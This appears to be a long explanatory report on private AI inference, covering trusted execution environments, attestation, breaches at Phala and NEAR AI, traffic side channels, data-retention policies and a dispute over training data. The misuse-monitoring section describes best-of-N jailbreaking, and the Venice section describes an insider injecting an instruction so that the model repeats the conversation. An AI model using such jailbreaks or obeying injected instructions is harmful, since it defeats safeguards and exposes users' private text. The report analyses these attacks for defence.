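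The client cannot test whether the hardware is secure, because a compromised chip can sign the same attestation report as a secure one. Users have to judge the hardware by the record of attacks on each kind of chip.

### What outsiders can verify about each service

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, lets outsiders examine more than any other large consumer service does. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production build. Apple's devices send data only to machines that can attest to running software listed in a public log. The log is append-only, so Apple cannot quietly remove a build.

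*OpenPcc* emphasises a weakness in the original system. Apple runs the service, makes the chips and operates the authority that certifies them, so the attestation amounts to Apple vouching for itself. In June 2026 Apple announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), any component in that setup that an attacker could use to extract user data relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A forger would then have to defeat both vendors' checks. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of the Google machines in the system and holds the attested keys in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

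Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, has a similar design. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), with protected AMD hardware around them. Google's machines check one another against "internal reference values", as The Hacker News reports, and outsiders cannot look those up. *OpenPcc* found no binaries (compiled programs) or source code available for inspection. Users have to rely on Google's description and a review by the security firm NCC Group.

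Anthropic has published a design but no service that customers can connect to and check. *OpenPcc* describes the company's 2025 paper, *Confidential Inference Systems*, as a high-level overview of a design in which a program outside the TEE passes data into it over a secure channel.

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the company processes requests in what it calls "attested confidential environments" and has set no date for a general release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI has not disclosed how the service works or who is testing it. The pilot customers may have received more detail, but others have only OpenAI's claim that it processes requests this way.

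Cohere's encrypted Model Vault went on sale in September 2026 at the same price as the ordinary version. Intel or AMD vouches for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU, so Cohere does not certify its own hardware. Cohere's documentation describes the code as open source and the builds as reproducible, but Kerner reports that Cohere still only planned to open the full serving stack (everything that handles a request on the server). The documentation may refer to some components and the plan to the rest. Customers would need to know which components are closed, because if even one of those sees the prompt, they can't verify that the prompt stays unreadable to Cohere.

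| System | Status | Who vouches for the hardware | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | in use since 2024 | Apple; outside vendors on Google Cloud | published binaries, part of the source, research tools |
| Google Private AI Compute | announced November 2025 | Google for its TPUs, AMD for CPUs | a review by NCC Group |
| Anthropic's paper | design only | not applicable | the paper |
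| OpenAI Private Inference | pilot since November 2026 | not disclosed | nothing public so far |
| Cohere encrypted Model Vault | on sale since September 2026 | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | signed fingerprints, source code at least in part |
| *OpenPcc* | research prototype | Intel and NVIDIA | the prototype's source |

*OpenPcc* includes a table of grades that warrants caution. It gives its own design full marks for anonymity and reproducible builds, but lists the relay and the reproducible image as future work. It also gives Google full marks for separating the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware, although Google fills both roles according to the accompanying text.

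### The objection that the code is secret

Matching fingerprints only identify the program that is running. If the provider keeps the code secret, the user can't tell whether that program saves prompts, even when the attestation is flawless.

Apple's main reply is to publish the binaries. An expert can work out what a compiled program does, and the public log prevents Apple from giving researchers one program and running another. But analyzing binaries is slow, and a few altered instructions among millions are easy to overlook. Apple therefore tries to make inspection easier and reward it. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* describes a virtual laboratory where researchers can examine the software, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says the company will consider a reward for any security flaw with a significant impact on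 the system.

A provider that wants to keep its code private can hire an outside firm to review it, as Google did with NCC Group. This gives users some assurance, but the firm reviews only one version, and the provider may replace it a week later. Users can't detect the change unless their client can match the fingerprint of the running code to the reviewed version.

Open source code with a reproducible build is the strongest safeguard, but somebody still has to read the code. *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent assessment of several services, found in May 2026 that every Phala model offered through a service called RedPill started from a development image whose launch script let the operator log in. The hardware had measured that script correctly, so a client that compared fingerprints would have found a match, and the operator could still have logged in and inspected the system.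 The assessment could detect this only because the script was available to read.

Each software update has to be checked again to make sure the provider still can't read requests. Apple's devices accept a new build once Apple has approved and listed it, so researchers may discover a bad build only after people have used it. The same assessment describes a client for another service, near-ai, that stops sending requests when the server's software changes, until a reviewer has approved the new version. This protects secrets better, but users have to wait for the review. A hospital might accept that delay to protect patient records, but most people asking for a recipe would not.

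### Computing on encrypted text

In an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, the company's server passes on messages without decrypting them. A TEE has to decrypt text before a hosted model can process it, so *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that AI has no end-to-end encryption and that private inference is the next best thing.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would remove the need to decrypt, because the provider computes on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result. The small RSA key shows how this is possible. This time the user holds the secret number 7. The user encrypts 2 as 2³ = 8, and 4 as 4³ = 64, which leaves 31 after division by 33. The provider multiplies the two encrypted numbers without knowing what they stand for:

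8 × 31 = 248 = 7 × 33 + 17

The user decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder, which is 8, or 2 × 4. RSA allows only multiplication of encrypted numbers, and this bare form of it isn't secure. FHE allows both addition and multiplication, which cover most of what a language model does, and it approximates the remaining steps.

With FHE, the user would no longer need to trust the provider's code or any chip in its data centre to keep the text secret. The provider could store every request indefinitely without being able to read any of them. Secrecy would depend on the encryption and on the user's own device, which holds the key. FHE alone would not show which model had answered, and it would not hide who sent a request or when.

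Cryptographic inference is currently too slow for ordinary use, so keeping a request to a large model secret from the provider still requires trusting a chip. THOR, a recent system that *OpenPcc* cites, generates about 0.2 tokens a second on a GPU, so a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes. The TEE prototype generates 88 tokens a second for a single user and would finish in under four seconds. Because it can also serve many users at once, its total throughput is about ten thousand times THOR's. SPRINT, another cryptographic system, splits the data among several machines whose operators must not collude, and requires the provider to retrain the model slightly before using it.

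## What attestation leaves out, and how attested services were breached

Private inference moves a user's trust from the provider's staff to the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For a private request to a large model, the TCB includes the CPU and GPU with their firmware, the operating system inside the TEE, the program that decrypts requests, the program that runs the model, any service that hands out keys, and the client that checks the evidence. The purpose of using a TEE is to keep the hypervisor and the provider's administrators outside the TCB.

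Each extra component adds risk. Suppose a TCB has 20 components and each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that attackers discover this year. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

With ten components it would be 18%. The 2% is invented, but it shows why designers try to keep the TCB small.

Attestation identifies the code in the TCB but can't show that the code is safe, because seriously flawed code can be hashed like any other code. It may also miss things that change how the code behaves. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an example from a system Meta built for WhatsApp, whose servers read some settings after the hardware had taken its measurements. A malicious employee could have used one of these settings to load extra code at start-up. That code might have copied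 every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts what these settings can contain. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the client sent no nonce, so anyone who stole a session key could have kept using it with old evidence.

### Evidence that nobody checks

Attestation protects a client only if the client checks the report, and several programs that check reports have skipped essential steps. Cure53's *Pentest Report ExpressVPN AI* (2026) lists missing verification of attestation signatures as a high-severity flaw. Without that step, an attacker can forge a report by copying the expected measurements into it.

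Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026) records a subtler mistake in dcap-qvl, Phala's library for checking evidence from Intel chips. The library downloads a signed file that identifies the component allowed to sign reports. Versions before 0.3.9 did not check the file's signature, so an attacker could have forged a file approving their own component. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Phala's *dstack security update* reports that a page showing customers the GPU's evidence did not verify NVIDIA's certificates, a check Phala has since added.

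Clients that check attestations can catch problems. *Is private inference real yet?* reports that on 5 May 2026 a strict client detected that the private inference service NEAR AI had answered with the model Qwen3.5-122B when the user had asked for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Phala: a server in developer mode

Phala sells only TEE-based inference. Its product page *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) advertises a GPU TEE, attestation and signed receipts for that model, and tells customers to authenticate this evidence with a verified client. On 21 and 22 October 2026, an intruder controlled a server that handled OpenRouter requests for the model. ENTER.CO reports that the intruder may have had access until 8 November, and that they also took application credentials from the affected virtual machines.

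In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) gives two causes for the breach. The intruder broke in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect, and the server was running in a developer bypass mode, which programmers use to test software without its usual safeguards. Miller, who reviews TEE services as a volunteer, argues that the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

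Phala had received warnings before the theft. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that live traffic was passing through software left in a developer bypass mode. In May, *Is private inference real yet?*, an assessment that Miller also runs, found development images with an operator login. It noted that Phala could close this route by switching to the production version of the same image. Nobody has shown that the October intruder used that login, but the attestation had correctly identified those images months earlier.

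Customers who connected through OpenRouter could not easily act on such evidence because they relied on the router to check the server before sending anything.

Phala and the other affected companies said they were tightening their controls, and advised users to replace any secrets their prompts had contained. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, but Miller found that it sent none after 11 November. This supports the reports that Phala was among the three providers OpenRouter removed. Miller identifies the other two as Atlas Cloud and GMI Cloud, based on a post on X, but ENTER.CO reports that Atlas Cloud withdrew its models voluntarily.

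Miller remarks that TEE providers are overrepresented among the removed companies, since they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens. This is weak evidence against TEEs, because intruders break into companies, so the comparison should use TEE providers' share of companies rather than their share of tokens. If four of OpenRouter's roughly 80 providers used TEEs, three providers drawn at random would include at least one of those four about 14% of the time.

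### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the TEE

NEAR AI, part of the group behind the NEAR blockchain, offered stronger evidence than most of its competitors. In August 2026, it announced that Intel's attestation service would verify its confidential workloads, and that each workload would return a token signed by Intel. This would give customers independent proof, so they would no longer have to accept NEAR AI's own assessment of its machines.

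Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. The flaw was in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the model. Its administrative function for updating a model's weights could execute code contained in the data it received. An administrator password should protect this function, but Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one. Only NEAR AI's proxy blocked outside requests to the function, and a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

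NEAR AI (2026) reported on 9 November that an attacker could have seen requests as the server processed them on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also moved from that server to other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. On an older deployment that did not use a TEE, the attacker reached 18 agents and took the agents' chat histories, settings and logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored private chats or uploaded files.

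Nothing in the attestation would have alerted a customer, because the hardware had measured the published software and the machine was running it. A client that accepts only approved software would have kept sending requests, since the flaw was in the approved software. Intel's signature made no difference either, because Intel vouches for the measurements and doesn't review SGLang. In terms of the earlier four-premise argument, the code that held the key stopped behaving as its developers intended.

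There had been public warnings about SGLang. *VU#281278*, a September 2026 security notice copied on thenote.app, lists six vulnerabilities in SGLang, most of which an attacker could exploit without logging in. SGLang's maintainers had not yet released fixes, and attempts to coordinate with them had failed. It isn't clear whether the attacker used any of these vulnerabilities.

NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its inference servers, reported it to the SGLang project, replaced credentials and took its Private Chat feature offline. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) adds that the company paused its cloud service during the investigation. According to NEAR AI's report, confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the TEE. The company also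 promises to examine the inference software as rigorously as the TEE.

### Venice: a key outside the encryption

Venice resells access to models, some of which run in TEEs at NEAR AI and Phala. Bednar (2026) explains in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that Venice's encrypted tier relies on a key bound to the TEE. According to *Venice AI private inference*, a page on a personal wiki, the user's device encrypts each prompt to that key, so Venice should be unable to read it.

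The user's program also sends a key with the request, for encrypting the answer. In November 2026 a security researcher known as KTibow reported that this reply key travelled in a header outside the encrypted part of the message. Venice's server rewrote that header on every request, so anyone who controlled the server could have substituted their own key and read the answers.

The earlier key exchange, with the public numbers 5 and 23, shows how. The user's program sends 10 as its reply key, the TEE picks the secret number 9 and announces 11, and both arrive at the key 20. Now an insider at Venice picks the secret number 13 and replaces the user's 10 with 21, the remainder when 23 divides 5¹³. The two calculations become

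TEE: 21⁹ leaves a remainder of 17

insider: 11¹³ leaves a remainder of 17

The TEE encrypts the answer with 17, which the insider also has. The insider can read the answer, re-encrypt it with the user's real key and pass it on. A signed receipt would not expose this. KTibow adds that an insider could insert an instruction to repeat the conversation, so the answer would reveal the request too.

KTibow reported a weakness in how the parties exchanged messages, not a theft, so the TEE could have been genuine and its attestation valid the whole time. *Is private inference real yet?* gave a green overall mark to only one model, one of Venice's, in the version of its table that recorded Phala's development images. The page warns that a green mark is not enough to establish privacy.

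The fix is to put the reply key inside the encrypted request, where Venice cannot replace it unnoticed. NEAR AI designed the faulty format, and Phala keeps it only for older clients.

### Who looks for these flaws

Much of the case for open, attested software rests on outsiders reading it. These readers look for places where the operator could change what runs without changing the measurements. Miller reports that nearly all of them are volunteers, and knows of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty (payment for reporting flaws) for this software.

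The one review not done by volunteers was a 2025 audit of dstack, the open-source software for running programs in TEEs. Phala and NEAR AI rely on dstack, and therefore so does Venice's encrypted service. Two zkSecurity consultants examined parts of it from 26 May to 13 June. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* recommended further audits, particularly of the key service and dcap-qvl. The missing signature check in dcap-qvl became known in January 2026.

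Phala reports that in June 2026 an attacker stole secrets from other customers' protected machines by replacing their start-up scripts with one that copied the secrets out. Saving the change restarted each machine, which then ran the script. The theft affected only machines using one of Phala's two kinds of key service, and Phala says it did not affect the attestation chain. A year earlier, zkSecurity had warned in one of its findings that pre-launch code could leak secrets under the default key service, which is a closely similar problem but may not be the same one.

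Volunteers also came close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. The company teemoon, which makes an Android client for NEAR AI, has published reviews of every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions needed no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected them, but it missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Anyone could read NEAR AI's configuration, so the attacker may have started from the same clues.

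Adding more reviewers doesn't help as much as one might expect. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed the flaw in Venice's encryption, including one by Miller and two by Bednar. If each had an independent 50% chance of finding it, all four would miss it only

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

of the time. They were hardly independent, though. All four examined the same code, and one person wrote two of them. KTibow came to it from another direction, as the author of a series that traces which companies really run the models that resellers offer.

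### Attacks on the hardware

The failures described so far were in software, but in 2025 researchers published three attacks that defeat the TEE hardware if the attacker has physical access to the server. Data travels between a server's processor and its memory chips over a set of wires called the memory bus. The attacker fits a small device, called an interposer, on this bus to observe or manipulate the encrypted traffic.

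Hacken's *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM* describes two of the attacks. Both use simple, cheap devices to attack SGX, an older Intel TEE, on servers with DDR4 memory, and neither relies on a software bug. The third, TEE.fail, targets the newer DDR5 memory that TDX servers use. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that it works against every Intel processor that currently supports TDX.

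The attacks exploit compromises that chip makers made to encrypt whole servers quickly. When the processor writes the same value to the same place in memory, the encrypted result is the same, so an observer can recognise repeats and gradually work out a secret. Server TEEs also lack some of the protection that older designs had against someone altering memory or restoring its earlier contents.

The most valuable secret on the machine is the key that signs attestation reports. An attacker who extracts it can read a protected program's data, or change the program, and still send users a report that the program is secure. The key can sign these reports even on a machine with another manufacturer's processor. NVIDIA's GPU reports don't identify the virtual machine that is using the GPU, so an attacker using TEE.fail can also present a valid report from a GPU they run elsewhere. One successful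 attack on a server in a garage could therefore let an ordinary server in a data centre pass as a protected one. A client that accepts only listed machines would reject the stolen key if the garage server wasn't on the list. This is one benefit of the list Apple keeps of its machines at Google.

Chip makers say their general-purpose TEEs do not fully protect against attackers with physical access. That position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data center's physical security. It is harder to accept for private inference, because a provider that owns its servers has physical access to them.

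After WireTap, Phala announced that it would abandon SGX for TDX and NVIDIA's protected mode, but the TEE.fail attack then worked against TDX too. Phala (2025) replied that this attack needs direct access to a running server and that its customers remained fully protected. It also conceded that attestation doesn't prove where a workload runs. Customers therefore need other evidence about the data centre, or must trust what the provider tells them.

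### What message sizes and timing reveal

Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length. This matters for language models because they often stream an answer one token at a time. Cloudflare's *Mitigar um ataque de canal lateral do comprimento de um token* gives an example from its own service, in answer to a question about Portugal. The packet carrying "Port" was 95 bytes long and the next, carrying "ug", was 93. An eavesdropper who knows that each packet has 91 bytes of overhead can calculate

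95 − 91 = 4 letters, then 93 − 91 = 2 letters

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained models to guess text from sequences of token lengths. In ideal conditions, they reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%. But an eavesdropper couldn't tell which reconstructions were right. Cloudflare responded by disguising the lengths.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that an eavesdropper can identify a conversation's topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, without recovering any words. The two Microsoft researchers trained classifiers on traffic from 28 popular models. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure where 100% means that every conversation on the chosen topic was ranked above all the others. An internet carrier, or a government that controls one, could use this method to find people who ask about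 a forbidden subject.

The TEE does not remove this leak. It encrypts the answer but does not hide the packets' sizes and arrival times, which the provider can now observe too. A relay does not hide them either unless it reshapes the traffic.

CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports how well three defences worked:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
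| Adding random padding to messages | lowered the classifier's score by about 4.5 points |
| Sending several tokens at once | very effective for some models, little help for GPT-4o-mini |
| Adding fake packets | weakened the attack but used up to three times the bandwidth |

None of them stopped the attack completely. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have deployed countermeasures.

A service could leak less by giving up streaming. If it waited for the whole answer and padded it to one of four standard lengths, the length would reveal at most two bits of information. The user would see nothing until the answer was complete, and the service would also have to standardize the waiting time, because a long delay suggests a long answer. A law firm might accept this for a confidential merger, but few people would want it in an ordinary chat.

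Such leaks also come from sources other than streaming. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects several related attacks, including one that extracted the contents of a confidential data store at more than 25 tokens a second.

### What better practice can fix

Ordinary care would have prevented the failures at Phala and NEAR AI and the weakness at Venice. A client can reject any machine whose measurements match a development image. Serving software can be built not to start until someone sets an administrator password, and a message format can put the reply key in the encrypted part of the message. These measures take little effort, and paid audits and bug bounties would give more people a reason to look for services that lack them. Routers that sell access to attested providers could check the evidence before forwarding anything, because most of their customers will never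 check it.

A flaw in the program that runs the model is harder to rule out. Designers can keep account data, long-lived keys and logs away from that program, which would have prevented much of NEAR AI's loss. They can also restart machines often, so that an intruder has to break in again. But whoever controls the program can still read the requests it is processing, and only computing on encrypted text would prevent that.

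Providers can likewise reduce but not eliminate the risks from physical access and traffic patterns. Chip makers could restore the stronger memory protections, with some loss of speed, and locked cages and cameras make tampering riskier. The remaining risks matter most to users worried mainly about the company that owns the servers, because its staff can reach the memory bus and watch every packet.

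## Retention, deletion and training use after the response

After responding to a request, the provider may keep its text to fix bugs, catch misuse or train its next model. Customers usually learn whether it does only from its published policies, such as a promise of zero data retention (ZDR).

### Evidence that no copy exists

A receipt can record that an event happened, but it cannot show that a provider kept no copy of a request. Copying a text leaves no mark on it, so a provider that deleted every copy can show a customer exactly the same evidence as a provider that kept one. Both can sign the statement "We deleted this request on 3 December", and an inspector could not search every disk, backup and laptop to find out which is lying.

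Attestation can let a customer establish that no program could have made a readable copy of a request, without having to search for copies. Private inference already provides most of this assurance if only the measured code can decrypt the request and that code neither stores nor forwards the text. The code must also erase the decryption key after use, so that no one can read the encrypted copies, even if they stay in a router's logs for years. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure, and it is the closest thing to a proof of deletion. It is still an inference from code and hardware, and a break-in like the one at NEAR AI can undermine it.

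A promise to delete data after 30 days is harder to attest than a promise never to store it. The encryption key has to survive restarts, so the program must save it somewhere, and an operator who copied the saved files could restore them on day 31. The program also needs to know the date, and if the host machine controls the clock, as it does with Nitro, the operator could extend the 30 days indefinitely. Independent time sources and hardware counters that only go up help with these problems, but the customer then has to trust them too.

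Training makes the problem worse, because whatever a model has learned from a text will remain in its weights even if the provider later deletes every copy of the text.

### The exceptions in a ZDR policy

OpenAI's documentation shows how much a policy called "zero" can leave in storage. By default, OpenAI keeps the prompts and responses of developers who use its programming interface for up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse. Since March 2023 it has not trained on this data unless the customer opts in. Customers whom OpenAI approves for ZDR can keep their text out of the logs, but some data may remain elsewhere:

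| What OpenAI may still store under ZDR | For how long |
|---|---|
| Encrypted intermediate values from the model, which save work when a prompt repeats | up to 24 hours |
| Spoken answers, so that a conversation can continue | 1 hour |
| Answers that a program collects later | about 10 minutes |
| Files, saved conversations and other features outside ZDR | often until the customer deletes them |
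| Images that may show child sexual abuse | no stated limit |

Most of the items on this list make the service faster or more useful, and none is sinister. The KV cache in the first row matters, however, because it can reveal prompts. A hospital that needs nothing to remain after the response would have to read the exceptions as carefully as the promise.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether they can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof.

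The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, who teaches at New York University, and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for almost a year. Alpöge works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but the two collaborated privately. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they made heavy use of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. Their drafts were in Codex throughout.

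Buckmaster asked OpenAI's staff whether the model had had access to those sessions or trained on them. In a statement quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he said they replied that the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer. He added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

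OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next evening it told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

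Both statements can be true, although the second sounds like a reversal, because the second is much narrower. The first covers data from both men, any OpenAI product and any period, while the second covers only one man's prompts to one product since about 9 July. Those two months include the August breakthrough, so the second statement, if accurate, rules out the most damaging possibility. It doesn't cover Alpöge's sessions or the earlier months of work. OpenAI may have been confident because new conversations take more than two months to reach its training data, in which case nothing from July could have arrived in time. This is a guess, as the statement that Smithsonian magazine quotes gives no reason.

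Comparing the proofs doesn't settle the question either. Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof uses an outside force, an approach that almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing. OpenAI answers that it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force, and that the proofs differ significantly. On the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the two teams proved different results, Buckmaster and Alpöge with a force and OpenAI without one. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the approaches appear to be different. These differences are fairly good evidence that the agents did not copy a finished proof, but weaker evidence that they did not pick up a small hint in training that one approach was promising.

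Another possible explanation involves no user data. OpenAI says it started on 1 September because it had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the great open problems. Willison asks whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to make a company spend millions of dollars to get there first. If so, OpenAI could have beaten its customers to a result without reading their drafts.

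### Records that could have settled it

To find out whether anyone opened the sessions, an investigator would need a log of every time a person or program read them from storage since the first session. The agents need a separate log because they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems they tried, so software would have to do most of the reading.

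Training is harder to trace. Searching the training data for the hash of a Codex session would prove very little, because removing a single name from the text changes the hash. De-identification is meant to remove names. It isn't meant to remove ideas. For example, OpenAI has released a tool called Privacy Filter that masks eight kinds of personal data, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. An unpublished argument about a vortex is none of these. (Nothing shows that OpenAI used this tool on Codex sessions.)

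The investigator would therefore need lineage records showing where each piece of training data came from and how each processing step changed it. If a program summarised a session and another model wrote practice problems based on the summary, the records would have to connect those problems to Buckmaster's account. They would also have to cover any earlier models whose output the new one had learned from. A list of the data as of 1 September would not be enough, because OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August and gave the agents a later version of it partway through the effort. OpenAI would also need to have publicly committed to the list's contents before the dispute began, or it could have edited them afterwards.

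Perfect lineage records could rule out any influence through training if they showed that nothing derived from the sessions was used, but they couldn't show whether data that was used made a difference. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without that data and repeat the whole effort, preferably several times, because one success or failure could be luck. Axios reports that OpenAI put the cost of solving the problem in the millions of dollars.

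| Question | Record needed | Would a receipt for each request settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did Buckmaster send these drafts on these dates? | signed receipts with an independent timestamp | yes |
| Did anyone at OpenAI open the sessions? | a complete log of every read | no |
| Did the agents see them? | a complete log of what the agents read | no |
| Did anything derived from them enter training? | lineage records for all training data | no |
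| Did it help the model find the proof? | repeated training and testing without the data | no |

Receipts would have proved only what nobody disputes, though they could still have helped Buckmaster and Alpöge if the two had needed to show when they had a particular idea. If the Codex sessions had run in a TEE whose code had no way to export them, they could not have reached a researcher or a training set, and the investigator would not have needed to check the logs.

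### Why misuse monitoring needs a memory

Keeping no copy of a request is the safest way to protect it, but a provider that deletes every request immediately can't connect an attacker's latest request to earlier ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* repeats an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, so the provider would need to see both to recognize possible preparation for a break-in.

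Another example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A filter that checks each request separately would block 297 of the 300 on average but never detect the campaign. Counting blocked requests per account would expose a clumsy attacker without storing any text, but it would not help much against someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts and several weeks.

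### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic initially dealt with this by storing the text itself. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and responses for 30 days on its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, even for businesses that previously had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* puts the limit for flagged text at two years.

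The stored text is a target for thieves. An intruder with one day of access can copy 31 days of requests from a provider that keeps them for 30 days, compared with one day of requests from a provider that stores nothing. Some customers refused to accept the retention rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI models reason, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its secret questions. Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular.

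Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers to develop an alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the 30 days of text in its own cloud account. An early version came out in late November. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the customer holds the encryption keys and that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans. If the software finds something suspicious, the customer gets an alert with details. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the text.

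The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal work until the new system is available to them, but Anthropic can withdraw this option.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026 to keep offering zero data retention. The customer stores its own requests and responses, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related ones together. When they find a worrying pattern, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, and decides whether to act. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

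A second version keeps the text on OpenAI's machines. In August, OpenAI said the customer would control the encryption keys and its own staff would have no copy. The current documentation describes an option called Private Retention, which appears to be the same thing, but doesn't specify who holds the keys. After written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for a particular model and keep the text this way instead. It can switch the customer to a stricter regime, in which its staff may read whatever its classifiers flag, if it considers that necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

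| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who holds the keys | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default | Anthropic or its cloud partner | the provider, or the customer on request if eligible | approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, customer storage | the customer's cloud account | the customer | the customer's staff |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | storage the customer controls | the customer, presumably | the customer's staff |
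| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI | the customer under the August plan; now unstated | no human reviewer, unless the law requires it |

### Whether anyone can verify the scanning

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises the central objection to both schemes, which is that the company's systems may still be able to see the text even if the company promises that its employees can't. Wherever the text is stored, a program written by the provider has to decrypt it to scan it.

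Attestation could answer much of this objection. The scanner would run in a TEE, and the customer's key server would release the decryption key only if the measurements matched a version that outsiders had examined. The customer would then have evidence that only the alert can leave the TEE. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure work, proposes using attestation and confidential computing for safety checks, and lists software updates and appeals among the difficulties.

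It is unclear whether PSP works this way or what, if anything, it attests. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor its documentation's description of PSP mentions a TEE or a measurement that a customer could check. OpenAI promised a white paper with the September rollout, and the documentation refers customers to one.

Limiting the signal to a category and a severity helps even if the scanner is dishonest. With 20 categories and five levels of severity (both numbers are invented), there are 100 possible alerts, and each can carry at most

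log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

A dishonest scanner would need 39 alerts to leak a 256-bit secret key, and the customer would probably wonder why there were so many. Leaking a long contract this way would take far too many alerts to be feasible. This limit holds only if the scanner has no other way to send data out, which attestation would again have to show.

Storing the text with the customer lets the customer's own cloud service log every time the scanner reads a file, but these logs provide no evidence about the original request. In both schemes, the provider's machines have to read the request to answer it and could copy it then, unless the customer also uses private inference. A court can also order a provider to preserve data it would normally delete.

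### False alarms and appeals

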